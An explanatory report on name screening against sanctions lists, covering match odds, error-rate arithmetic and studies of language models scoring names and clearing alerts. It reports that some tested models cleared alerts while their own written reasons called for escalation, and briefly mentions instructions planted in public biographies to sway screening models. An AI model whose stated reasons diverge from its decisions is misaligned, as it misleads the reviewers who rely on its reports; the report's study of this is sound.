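An example with invented figures shows how much each field contributes. Suppose the odds that a given customer is a given listed person are 1 to 10 million before any details are compared. One person in 200 has the listed first name, and one in 100 has the surname. Each name agrees in 90% of true matches, so agreement on both multiplies the odds by 180 × 90, or 16,200. Full birth dates agree by chance in one of every 20,000 pairs, and birth years in one of every 60. Each agrees in 95% of true matches.

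| What the records show | Odds that they describe one person |
|---|---|
| Both names agree, no birth date on the list | 1 to 600 |
| Both names agree, birth year agrees | 1 to 11 |
| Both names agree, full birth date agrees | 31 to 1 |
| Both names agree, birth dates conflict | 1 to 12,000 |

A missing date multiplies the odds by one, leaving them unchanged. Agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. If only one person in 100,000 had the surname, agreement on the names alone would make a match slightly more likely than not. ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works* describes a commercial score that takes both rarity and year of birth into account. The score is the predicted probability that an analyst would escalate the alert, not the probability that the match is true. If analysts tend to escalate a certain kind of name too readily, an accurate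 score will reflect that tendency.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields are independent, but first names and surnames are correlated. A woman with the surname Haddad is more likely than the average customer to be called Samira, so the calculation exaggerates the evidence that two women called Samira Haddad are the same person. In a weighted total, agreement on weak fields can also outweigh a decisive conflict. The OpenSanctions program that scored the two men named Khalid Mehmood at 0.98 is a logistic regression on 18 features of each pair, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues attribute the error to the lack of any reasoning about conflicts in individual fields.

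### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a piece of text, so that texts the network treats as similar get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Software can represent each name as a list of numbers and compare two names by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Unlike edit distance, this method does not require the names to share an alphabet, so the software can compare a Latin spelling on a passport with the Cyrillic original on a watchlist.

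Huyut added embeddings to the letter-based screen, keeping up to three of the closest entries for each customer if their similarity was at least 0.79. That cutoff came from a trial run, where it was the lowest value that added no more than one alert per ten customers from the general population. The embeddings found 22 of the 83 listed people whom the first screen had missed, and half of those 22 had Cyrillic names. They still produce a single score, so the bank again has to choose a threshold, and the score does not show a reviewer why the names matched.

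### Asking a language model for a judgment

A language model can compare two whole records, but it is slow. The larger models that Allen and Hatfield tested took an average of 0.45 seconds per pair. At that speed, checking 10 billion pairs one after another would take more than 140 years. Language models therefore usually work on pairs that faster methods have already selected.

Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade that uses the model only for uncertain cases. The software accepts identical names at once and calculates a letter-based score for the rest. It treats scores above 98 as matches and scores below 45 as different names, and sends everything in between to the model. Both Gadhafi and the Garcias would go to the model. A listed person whose name was spelled differently enough to score below 45 would not, so the cascade also has a cutoff below which it misses true matches.

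The model's task depends on its instructions. Allen and Hatfield gave it a few examples and asked for a score from 0 to 100. Most of its scores were near 0 or 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 made little difference. The choice of threshold therefore matters less, but a bank can no longer use it to trade false matches for missed ones, or the reverse.

Huyut asked for a decision under written rules instead. Each model received the customer's name, birth date and nationality, the full list entry, and a 291-word policy like the one a bank gives its first reviewers. The policy allows a reviewer to clear an alert only on clear evidence:

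- The customer's birth date conflicts with every date on the entry. A swapped day and month, a year that is off by one, or one wrong digit in the day does not count as a conflict.
- The customer's name is a different name from every name and alias on the entry. A different spelling, transliteration or word order, or a missing part, does not make it a different name.

Everything else goes to a second reviewer, as does any alert where the software cannot read the model's answer. The model returns a judgment on the name (same, variant or different), a judgment on the date (match, minor discrepancy or conflict), a decision and a reason. For Haddad, it should report a variant name and a conflicting date, and clear the alert. The word "Tripoli" has no effect because the policy gives it no weight.

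A reviewer can check the date and name judgments separately, which isn't possible with a single score. The written reason is a less reliable account of the decision. One of the three models in Huyut's test cleared some alerts even though it wrote in its explanation that they should be escalated.

### Why context helps a model

The names of the Austrian villages Schlins and Schruns differ in two of their seven letters, and so do Gadhafi and Qaddafi, which are spellings of the same surname. Counting the differing letters therefore can't separate two different names from two spellings of one name. Telling them apart requires facts about the world, and a language model has learned many such facts from its training text.

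OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes two matching decisions on real records. In the first, the company's older matching program gave a match score of 0.97 to two records of local politicians, one a substitute council member in Schlins and the other in Schruns. A language model recognised these as different villages and rejected the match. In the second, one model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name, birth month and ethnicity agreed. Another model, instructed to look for reasons to distrust the first, found that one man represented Ningxia in the National People's Congress and the other Gansu. The pair went to a human analyst, as happens whenever the two models disagree.

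A program that compares strings can measure how similar two fathers' names look, but someone has to add the rule that people with different fathers are different people. A model can apply that rule without a feature built for it. OpenSanctions also gives its models written instructions for each kind of list, such as a warning not to merge the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA.

Context can mislead a model too. OpenSanctions found that models had trouble recognizing that a defence minister could later become prime minister, because the jobs were so different. The company also expects that someone will eventually plant instructions to a model in a public biography. Banks' private notes contain opinions about customers that have nothing to do with identity. Gadhafi is an easy test for a model because many news reports use each spelling of his name. Models have far less text to learn from when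 a little-known person has an equally variable name.

### When the list has no birth date

Under Huyut's policy, a watchlist entry without a birth date cannot conflict with the customer's birth date. If the names agree, the model has no permitted reason to clear the alert and must pass it to the second reviewer, who has the same two records.

Asking the customer for more documents does not fix this, because the missing date of birth is the listed person's. OFAC suggests collecting a birth certificate or driver's licence, but these establish the customer's own date of birth. OFAC also suggests comparing the customer's passport with published photographs, but this is meant for well-known figures such as government leaders. Under Huyut's policy, a different nationality is not enough on its own either.

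Huyut's test does not measure how often this happens, because it left out list entries with no birth date, the ones that make it hardest to clear a namesake.

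## What the error rates measure

Screening has four possible outcomes, because a customer is either on the list or not, and the software either raises an alert or doesn't. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, 20 of whom are on a sanctions list. Its software flags 95% of the listed customers and 1% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 19 | 1 | 20 |
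| Not on the list | 10,000 | 989,980 | 999,980 |
| Total | 10,019 | 989,981 | 1,000,000 |

The bank has 10,000 false matches and one missed match. Three rates follow from the table:

detection rate = listed people flagged ÷ all listed people = 19 ÷ 20 = 95%

false alert rate = unlisted people flagged ÷ all unlisted people = 10,000 ÷ 999,980 = 1%

false share of alerts = unlisted people flagged ÷ everyone flagged = 10,000 ÷ 10,019 = 99.8%

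People often confuse the last two because they call both "the false positive rate". LSEG's *False Positives*, a guide from the company that owns the World-Check database, uses the statistical definition, false positives divided by all legitimate transactions, which gives the bank a rate of 1%. Vendors and journalists more often mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 99.8% for the same software.

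Accuracy, the share of all customers the software classifies correctly, is even less useful. The bank's software is 99% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.998% accurate. For this reason, *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the research, strongly advises against using accuracy.

### Why almost every alert is false

The explanation is the base rate, which is the share of listed people among everyone screened. In this bank it is one in 50,000. The software is 95 times as likely to flag a listed customer as an unlisted one, but there are 50,000 times as many unlisted customers, so only one alert in 527 is true. If d is the detection rate, f the false alert rate and p the base rate, then

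false share of alerts = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

Better detection would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false. Software that caught all 20 listed people would add one true alert to the 10,019, and 99.8% of alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be true, the software could flag only 19 of the 999,980 unlisted customers, a false alert rate about 500 times lower than its current one.

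Allen and Hatfield found that larger language models cut false matches by 92% on average, compared with the best letter-based method they tested. If the bank achieved the same cut, about 800 false alerts would remain alongside the 19 true ones. Of all alerts, 98% would still be false, but the bank would check 9,200 fewer customers. The false share of alerts is therefore a poor measure of improvement, because it barely changes even when most of the work for reviewers and trouble for customers disappears.

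The base rate affects the reviewers' results too. If they wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 false alerts, they would confirm ten innocent customers as sanctioned. Even if they also confirmed all 19 real matches, about a third of the people with frozen accounts would be innocent.

The same software gives very different results on different lists. The next table keeps the 95% detection rate and the 1% false alert rate and changes only the number of listed people. The figure for PEPs is invented.

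| Who is screened | Listed people per million | True alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers against a sanctions list | 20 | 19 | 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Customers against a PEP database | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| A test set in which half the records match | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

A bank that reports one figure for all its alerts is therefore partly reporting how many politicians it has as customers.

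### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

Vendors and trade journalists often write that 90 to 95% of alerts are false, and some apply the figure to name screening. The older sources for the figure are about transaction monitoring, in which software looks for suspicious payment patterns, such as large cash deposits or money that is quickly transferred out again. It does not depend on comparing names with a list.

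The earliest of these sources is a June 2010 survey by ACAMS, a professional association of anti-money-laundering specialists, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young. They asked compliance officers at large financial institutions what percentage of their transaction monitoring alerts were "productive". According to ACAMS's *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), just over 50 people from more than 20 countries answered. More than half estimated 10% or less, and a fifth estimated less than 3%. The average was 24% because several people reported more than 50%. Productive alerts were those worth investigating, even if the investigation found nothing suspicious, so the share that uncovered real wrongdoing was probably lower. The survey did not check the estimates against the firms' records.

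The range of 90 to 95% appears in a guest post for the vendor DataVisor. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes it to a report by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and applies it to transaction monitoring. Academic papers give similar figures and also take them from other publications:

- *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98% for rule-based systems and cites a publication by Lannoo and Parlour.
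- *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of one bank, gives "over 90%" and cites a 2020 paper by Han and colleagues.
- The 2022 review that advises against accuracy gives "over 98%" and cites a 2019 article by the consultancy McKinsey.

Later writers changed what the number describes. ACAMS Today's *Instant Payments* uses McKinsey's "up to 90%" for transaction monitoring to explain delays caused by sanctions alerts. The payments consultancy RedCompass Labs writes that banks reject as many as 95% of payments by people whose names resemble a sanctioned person's. That would be the rate of false alerts among namesakes, which can't be inferred from the fact that 95% of alerts are false. At the example bank, 99.8% of alerts are false, but the table doesn't show how many namesakes the software let through.

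The evidence on name screening itself is thinner. The Global Treasurer's *False positives* (2015) states that 75 to 85% of a typical bank's customer-screening alerts are false, and that each alert costs about £20 to review. It does not say who produced these figures.

The best official figure comes from the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its law on instant payments, available in the document register of the Council of the EU. Payment firms told the Commission that between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments raised a sanctions alert, and that the alert was false in "as much as 99.8%" of cases. A public factsheet, the European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022), gave the 99.8% without "as much as". The figures come from firms' own reports and industry feedback, and the firms had a reason to complain because they wanted simpler rules. But the 99.8% is close to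 what the base rate predicts. The resulting law gives no figure, and its preamble, quoted in JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, refers only to a "large majority" of flagged transactions.

The range from 0.4% to 9.4% matters more to customers than the 99.8%. At a false alert rate of 0.4%, the example bank would stop 4,000 innocent customers, and at 9.4% it would stop 94,000. The false share of alerts would rise only from 99.5% to 99.98%. High alert rates also occur outside Europe. A witness whose firm has millions of clients told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the firm screens hundreds of thousands of transactions a day and gets 40,000 to 50,000 potential matches, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

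The reports match the arithmetic, so it is well established that most alerts are false. The evidence that 90 to 95% of them are false is much weaker. That range comes from estimates about transaction monitoring, and it is probably too low for sanctions lists, though it may be about right for databases of politically exposed persons (PEPs).

### Why banks rarely measure missed matches

A bank can count its false matches because a reviewer looks at every alert. To calculate its detection rate, it would also have to know how many listed customers the screening missed, which the alerts do not show. In the example, the missed person is one of 989,981 customers with no alert.

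Checking a sample does not solve the problem. If reviewers examined 10,000 of those customers at random, they would have a 1% chance of including the listed one. For a 95% chance they would have to examine about 940,000, which would cost about £19 million at £20 each. Without an alert, they would also have no list entry to compare each customer with, so they might not recognise the listed one. Even if a bank knew all 20 listed customers, that would be too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the software flagged 19 of the 20, its long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

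Wrongly cleared alerts are easier to find, since the bank has a file on each one. Singapore's financial regulator has warned of lapses that led reviewers to dismiss true matches, according to Waystone's *MAS paper on strengthening AML/CFT name screening practices*. But true matches are rare among cleared alerts, so a random sample can easily miss them. If the example bank's reviewers wrongly clear one true alert, a random check of 500 cleared alerts has a 5% chance of including it.

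Banks' internal reports reflect what banks can count. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2018), suggested giving senior managers information such as alert volumes and details of false positives and genuine hits. It did not mention missed matches, although its list was open-ended. The FCA found that many British firms track true matches and false positives, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. If managers see only these figures, raising the threshold will look like an improvement, because false alerts fall at once and the figures leave out any new missed matches. Bank of Scotland discovered its missed match only through an investigation of a related account.

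### Why a test score does not describe a bank's queue

Researchers get around the missing information by building test sets with known answers. Allen and Hatfield took 689 organisation names and addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four strings: an identical one, a variant, a similar one for a different organisation or address, and an unrelated one. Half of the resulting 2,756 pairs are true matches. Allen and Hatfield note that they did not try to reproduce a working screening system.

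A detection rate from such a test can carry over to a bank if the invented variants resemble the ones that real customers use, because the rate depends only on the true matches. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, does not carry over. The example bank's software would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the pairs match, but 0.2% on the bank's customers. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate, does not carry over either.

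The false alert rate also needs converting, because a test measures it per pair of records, while a bank needs it per customer and compares each customer with the whole list. If software wrongly matches one pair in a million and the list has 10,000 entries, about 1% of customers will get a false alert. But half of the non-matching pairs in Allen and Hatfield's test are deliberate near misses, and few of a bank's customers resemble a listed person that closely. These near misses make the test harder than ordinary screening, while comparing only one pair at a time makes it far easier, so a bank can't read its workload directly from the results.

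### Weighing the two errors

A bank that knew its error rates would still have to decide how many false matches to accept for each missed match it avoids. A simple formula adds up the costs at a given threshold:

total cost = (false alerts × cost of a false alert) + (missed matches × cost of a missed match)

The invented figures below show what might happen at the example bank as it lowers its threshold.

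| Threshold | False alerts | Missed matches | Extra false alerts for each extra match caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 500 | 5 | |
| 90 | 2,000 | 3 | 750 |
| 85 | 10,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 80 | 40,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 catches one more listed person and adds 30,000 false alerts. This is worthwhile only if a missed match is more than 30,000 times as bad as a false alert. The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed match is, and people who count different consequences will choose different thresholds.

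| Who is weighing the errors | Cost of a missed match | Cost of a false alert | Ratio | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that expects a penalty like Bank of Scotland's | £160,000 | £20 | 8,000 | 85 |
| The same bank, if it expects the authorities to find one missed match in ten | £16,000 | £20 | 800 | 90 |
| A bank that faces the maximum American penalty and pays $10 per review | $377,700 | $10 | 37,770 | 80 |
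| Someone who adds £100 for each flagged customer's trouble | £160,000 | £120 | 1,333 | 90 |
| Someone who also puts the public harm of a missed match at £1 million | £1,000,000 | £120 | 8,333 | 85 |

The bank's calculation leaves out the customer's lost time and most of the harm that a sanctioned person can do with an open account. Counting the lost time would favor flagging fewer people, and counting the harm would favor flagging more, so a bank that considers only its own costs does not necessarily flag too many. KYC360's *Reducing Screening False Positives in Banking* reports that the FCA found some systems that produced many false positives and others that were not sensitive enough to detect sanctioned people.

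Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp, would weigh the errors differently. A 1% false alert rate is an average over all customers, and most of them never trigger an alert, while her name may trigger one at every bank she tries. The harm an alert does her depends on what happens next. If a reviewer clears it within minutes, she may never know. If the bank refuses her the account or freezes her salary, £100 is far too low an estimate of that harm.

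Cheaper reviews lower a bank's best threshold. If a language model cut the cost of clearing an alert from £20 to £2, the ratio for the bank in the first row would rise from 8,000 to 80,000, and its best threshold would fall from 85 to 80. The bank would then catch the last listed customer, but it would flag 40,000 innocent people instead of 10,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how quickly and accurately the model clears those people.

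## What language models change in the error rates

A language model can score pairs of names in place of a letter-based method, so that its scores decide who triggers an alert, or it can review alerts that other software has raised. A model that scores names may catch listed people whom a letter-based method would miss. A model that reviews alerts can clear false matches, but it can also wrongly clear true ones, and it cannot catch listed people the software missed because it receives only the alerts.

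Allen and Hatfield tested language models as scorers, and Huyut tested them as reviewers. Smith and colleagues had models decide whether two complete records describe the same person or organisation, which matters for both scoring and reviewing.

### Scoring names and addresses

Half of the 2,756 pairs that Allen and Hatfield tested are easy, because the two strings are either identical or unrelated. For the other half, GPT-4o wrote a plausible variant and a plausible near miss for each OFAC entry in the test, and the researchers checked its suggestions in batches of about 25. For an invented company, ABC International Ltd., the variant is "ABC Int'l Limited" and the near miss is "A&C International LLC".

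The researchers then ran eight other models on every pair and compared them with letter-based methods at thresholds from 80 to 95. The models were a larger and a smaller one from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova). The larger models made 91% fewer false matches than the average letter-based method and found about 40% more of the true ones. Some of that gain came from recognising abbreviations such as "ltd", which a short list of replacement rules also handles. After the researchers cleaned the text, the gain in detection fell to about 17%.

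The strongest method compared with the language models was the weighted ratio, which picks among several letter-based scores according to the length of the strings. Compared with it, the larger models found 11% more true matches and made 92% fewer false ones, while the smaller models found as many true matches and made 80% fewer false ones.

The 11% is a relative gain. Since no system can find more than 100% of the true matches, the older weighted ratio must have found at most about 90% of them. Half the true pairs were identical strings, which any method catches, so it found at most about 80% of the variants. The letter-based methods gave variants and near misses similar scores on average, so a threshold that excluded one group also excluded much of the other. The language models mostly scored variants above 90 and near misses below 10.

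These results do not carry over to Samira Haddad, the pharmacist in Antwerp, because the test included no personal names. Allen and Hatfield left them out because OFAC's lists contain many transliterations of people's names, and judging similarity of sound was beyond the study. They chose entries from only ten countries whose languages they could check themselves, including the United States, France, Germany and Australia. Addresses made up 62% of the entries, and the models' advantage in scoring near misses was larger for addresses than for names. Another language model wrote the difficult pairs, which may also have helped the tested models, since models trained on similar text may treat similar variants as plausible.

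### Sending only the uncertain pairs to a model

Speed is the main obstacle to using a model as the scorer. The letter-based methods compared 400 pairs in about 7 milliseconds, while the larger models took three minutes on average. Allen and Hatfield's cascade, which settles identical, very similar and very different strings without a model, cut that average to 99 seconds. The cascade took 49 seconds with the fastest of the larger models.

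The cascade was as accurate as using a model for every pair, but the researchers had chosen its two cutoffs, 45 and 98, from the distribution of scores and outcomes in their own results. A bank with different customers would have to find its own cutoffs, and if it set the lower one too high, some true matches would be discarded before reaching the model. The time saved also depends on the mix of pairs. Half the pairs in the test were identical or unrelated, so about half could skip the model. At a bank, the quick search has already discarded most unrelated names, so a larger share of the remaining pairs will be uncertain.

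Reviewing alerts takes far less computing than scoring everyone. The example bank with a million customers had 10,019 alerts, and a model taking 0.45 seconds for each would review them all in about 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield expect payments, which have to clear almost immediately, to need a cascade, while account opening and lending could rely more heavily on models.

### Comparing whole records

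Smith and colleagues used 755,540 pairs of records that OpenSanctions had labelled as the same or different while merging data from 293 sources. The records describe people, companies, ships and public offices. The models received both records in full, with instructions to look for contradictions, such as different dates or identity numbers, and to treat the records as a match if there were none.

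The researchers reported each outcome as a share of all pairs. Dividing the wrong matches by the number of pairs that describe different entities, and the missed matches by the number of true pairs, gives these error rates:

| Method | Different entities wrongly matched | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' older rule-based program | 62% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% |
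| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 7.9% |

GPT-4o removed nearly all the rule-based program's wrong matches and missed only slightly more true ones than the program did. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, made a few fewer wrong matches than GPT-4o but missed almost nine times as many true ones. Smith and colleagues attribute the models' errors mainly to names in different scripts and to small mistakes in the data, such as a date off by one day, which the models treated as proof that the records described different people.

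The rule-based program's 62% is partly due to a low threshold. The researchers ran it at 0.15 on a scale that ends at 1, and OpenSanctions prefers to catch every possible match and let its analysts reject the false ones. A higher threshold would have produced fewer wrong matches but missed more real ones. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the quick search had already removed records with nothing in common. The 62% is therefore not the share of its customers a bank should expect to stop.

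Changing a model's instructions can move its errors from one kind to the other. In one study, an automatic tool tried out different instructions and kept those that scored best on 200 labelled pairs. With the new instructions, Llama's rate of wrong matches fell from 37% to about 6%, but its rate of missed matches rose from 1.3% to 6%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection, rose from 94.1 to 95.9. A bank that tuned its model by this score would record an improvement while missing more than four times as many listed people. DeepSeek's rate of missed matches also rose, from 0.7% to 2.1%, as its F1 score improved.

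These missed-match rates are probably all too low. When analysts merge two records of a politician, the database automatically merges the linked records of the offices that the politician held. These automatic merges, which no analyst judged, make up 34% of the pairs and 44% of the true matches. If a model got all of them right, its missed-match rate on the pairs that analysts did judge would be about 1.8 times the overall rate, or 1.6% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude Opus 4.5. The wrong-match rates do not change, because the automatic merges include no pairs of different entities.

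Only 38% of the pairs compare one person with another. Both records in each pair come from public sources, while a bank compares a public entry with its own customer file. The analysts sometimes had little evidence, so some of the models' errors may be errors in the labels. Some models were tested on few pairs. GPT-5.2 Pro was tested on 800, and its 1.3% miss rate represents about eight matches. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and developers have released newer ones since. Scores rose steadily between 2023 and 2025, but the Claude results show that a newer model with a good overall score can miss more true matches than an older one.

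### Clearing alerts under a written policy

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested three open-weight models on the first reviewer's job of clearing an alert or passing it to a second reviewer under the 291-word policy. A bank can run open-weight models on its own computers without sending customer data elsewhere.

Of the 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 were modelled on listed people, and half of those had a small birth date discrepancy of a kind the policy says to ignore. The other 11,000 were innocent. Some had a listed person's name but a birth date at least five years away, some had a listed person's birth date and a similar-looking surname, and the rest resembled the general population. The letter-based screen raised 5,823 alerts across all 12,200 customers, and adding embeddings increased the number to 7,383.

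Huyut compared the models with a simple program that applies the policy's date clause exactly. It clears an alert when the dates conflict and passes on everything else. The results for the letter-based screen were:

| Who reviews the alerts | Innocent customers passed on, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared, all data | Listed people wrongly cleared, faulty records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
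| Nobody (every alert passed on) | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models cut the work that the date rule left for second reviewers by between 31% and 98%. The reduction came from customers who shared a listed person's birth date and had a similar surname. The date rule sends all of these customers to second reviewers because the dates match, whereas a model can recognise that the surnames differ. Of the 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered an alert, Gemma sent seven to second reviewers and the date rule sent 298.

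Before running the test, Huyut registered a safety standard under which a model would pass if its rate of wrong clearances was shown to be less than two percentage points above the date rule's. All three models passed. But the date rule had apparently cleared 1.8% of the listed people, when it should have cleared none, because Huyut had meant none of them to have a conflicting date. The program that generated the customers was meant to make only small changes to their birth dates, but a fault made the change large enough to count as a conflict for 21 of them.

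The scoring penalised the date rule for clearing these customers, as the policy required, and credited the models for passing nearly all of them on, against the policy. With the faulty records removed, the date rule cleared no listed people and every model failed the safety standard. The models' error rate could plausibly exceed the rule's by as much as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Huyut published both analyses. The corrected one came after the results were known, but it is more credible because it removes records that were wrong regardless of how the models handled them.

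The three models mostly made different kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek wrongly cleared 21 listed people, 18 of them because it treated a small date discrepancy as a conflict, although it is not one under the policy. Gemma wrongly cleared 17, and in 11 of these cases it had treated a variant of the listed name as a different name. Qwen wrongly cleared 24, and in 17 of these cases it had correctly classified the name as a variant and the date as compatible but still cleared the alert.

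Qwen's mistakes are hard to catch by reading its reasons, because the reasons were correct. A simple program can catch them by comparing the assessments with the decision. An auditor can also change a fact and see whether the decision changes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) did this with alerts about suspicious payments. Its best system cited real evidence in 98% of its citations, but scored only 0.76 on whether its decisions and reasons changed coherently when the researchers altered the facts. The payment data were synthetic, so the figures do not apply to name screening, but the method does. If an auditor changed Haddad's birth date to that of the listed Samira Hadad, a model that reasons from the dates should stop clearing her alert.

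Huyut's test may understate or overstate how well language models screen real customers. The models were of moderate size and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better. But the invented customers are tidier than real ones, because every listed customer is a copy of a list entry with one or two controlled changes. The test also included far fewer ordinary customers for each list entry than a bank has, so the figures per 1,000 customers do not predict a bank's workload.

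### Why the studies disagree about missed matches

| | Allen and Hatfield | Smith and colleagues | Huyut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Score two strings from 0 to 100 | Decide whether two records describe one entity | Clear an alert or pass it on |
| Test data | 2,756 pairs for each model | Samples of 755,540 labelled pairs | 12,200 invented customers, up to 7,383 alerts |
| Personal names | None | 38% of pairs compare two people | All |
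| Compared with | Best letter-based method, thresholds 80 to 95 | Rule-based program with a very low threshold | Exact date rule |
| False matches | 92% fewer | From 62% to 4% (GPT-4o) or 3% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 31% to 98% fewer |
| Missed matches | 11% more true matches found | From 0.5% to 0.9% (GPT-4o) or 7.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | From 0% to between 1.6% and 2.2% |
| Main weakness | Ten countries, and a model wrote the hard pairs | Automatic merges make the missed-match rates look low | Tidy invented customers, no human reviewers |

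The best models cut false matches sharply in all three studies. This is the firmest finding because it held against very different methods. Missed matches fell in one study and rose in the other two, and much of the difference comes from the methods the models were compared with. Allen and Hatfield compared theirs with letter-based methods at thresholds high enough to lose many true variants, which left room for improvement. The rule-based programs in the other two studies missed almost nothing because they flagged nearly every doubtful case, whereas a model that judges those cases will sometimes dismiss a true match.

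### A fixed rule for dates and a model for names

Huyut proposes that a fixed rule compare the birth dates and a model judge only the names. The rule would clear Haddad's alert on its own, because her birth date is 24 years from Hadad's. The model would handle only the customers whose birth dates do not rule them out.

Huyut did not test this arrangement, but the causes of the wrong clearances allow a rough estimate of its effect. If the mistakes about dates were removed and nothing else changed, DeepSeek's wrong clearances would fall from 21 to 3 of the 1,097 listed people, Gemma's from 17 to 11, and Qwen's from 24 to 18. A check that Qwen's decisions agree with its assessments would catch 17 of the remaining 18. These are best cases, since a model that wrongly saw a conflict in the dates might also have got the name wrong.

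The division removes the model's avoidable errors, but the trade-off between the two kinds of error remains. Gemma would save second reviewers the most work but would still clear 1% of listed people because of their names. DeepSeek would clear about 0.3% but save much less work. Huyut would also let the model clear an alert on the name alone only when its confidence is high and the name could not be a close transliteration of the listed one. This would prevent some of the remaining errors but send more innocent customers to a second reviewer.

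A fixed date rule also depends on the quality of the list. If an entry has no birth date, the rule cannot clear anyone, and the decision depends on how the model compares the names. If it has the wrong date, the rule will clear the listed person every time. Huyut's figures cover neither situation.

### Results from live systems

Only one published study gives both error rates for a model on a company's real alerts. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, tested a system called ARIA on alerts from TikTok Pay, a payment service where a match usually prevents the applicant from opening an account. They used 11,846 cases in order of arrival, of which only 156 were true matches.

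ARIA makes a provisional decision and then answers a set of questions about it, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rule. If it rates its own confidence as moderate or low, it asks a human expert. It stores the expert's answer as a dated rule and marks any older rule that the answer replaces. The researchers limited how many questions it could ask. The counts below follow from the rates they report for versions based on GPT-4o:

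| System | True matches missed, out of 156 | Non-matches wrongly matched, out of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46 (29%) | 4,046 (35%) |
| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions | 17 (11%) | 2,308 (20%) |
| ARIA, unlimited (3,121 questions) | 9 (6%) | 1,386 (12%) |

These error rates are far higher than those in the tests with invented data or labelled pairs. GPT-4o missed about 1% of true matches in the OpenSanctions test and 29% at TikTok Pay. Real applicants leave fields blank and make mistakes, and TikTok Pay's rules were ambiguous and kept changing, whereas Huyut's models had one short policy that settled every case. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, a bank that chose a model by its benchmark score could badly misjudge how it would perform on the bank's own alerts.

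Asking experts for help lowered both of ARIA's error rates, and the experts' explanations added to the benefit. When ARIA could ask 100 questions, it found 79% of the true matches if the experts gave only the correct answers and 83% if they could also explain the rule. A simpler system that asked for help whenever its confidence score was low did nearly as well. With 1,000 questions, it missed about three more of the 156 true matches than ARIA did.

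Even with no limit on questions, ARIA asked about only a quarter of the cases and still missed nine true matches, probably because it was confident about these people and so never asked. When a system chooses which cases to show a human, its confident mistakes can go unnoticed. The researchers give the human experts a perfect score on both measures, as they would get if their own decisions served as the right answers. An expert took about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch, and ARIA took 0.41 minutes.

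Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, report much better results from Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company with more than 250 million users. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, first to split Indian names into their parts and then to decide whether two names belong to the same person. On 50,000 real pairs of names from identity checks, 99.95% of the model's matches were correct, and it found 98.9% of the true matches. The company has stopped reviewing such cases by hand.

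Dream11's task is easier than watchlist screening because it compares two records that a user has supplied, such as a tax card and a bank account, and in most cases they belong to the same person. The errors also have opposite consequences. At Dream11, a missed match blocks an honest user, who can complain to customer service, and the company relies on these complaints to correct its remaining errors. In watchlist screening, a missed match lets a listed person open an account, and that person has no reason to complain.

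Other industry reports measure the time saved. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its AI agents halve the time staff need to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Full investigations are harder than comparing names, and the best of 14 models passed only 43% of the tasks in a benchmark of anti-money-laundering investigations (Randall, 2026, *Can AI spot AML red flags?*).

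### Fewer visible errors and more hidden ones

When a model takes over the first review, false matches fall. Customers notice shorter waits, and managers see fewer alerts reach the second reviewer. The wrong clearances that the model adds are hard to notice, because the listed person's account stays open and the file contains a written reason for clearing the alert that may look sound. The European duty of human intervention may not cover these clearances, so no person may ever review them.

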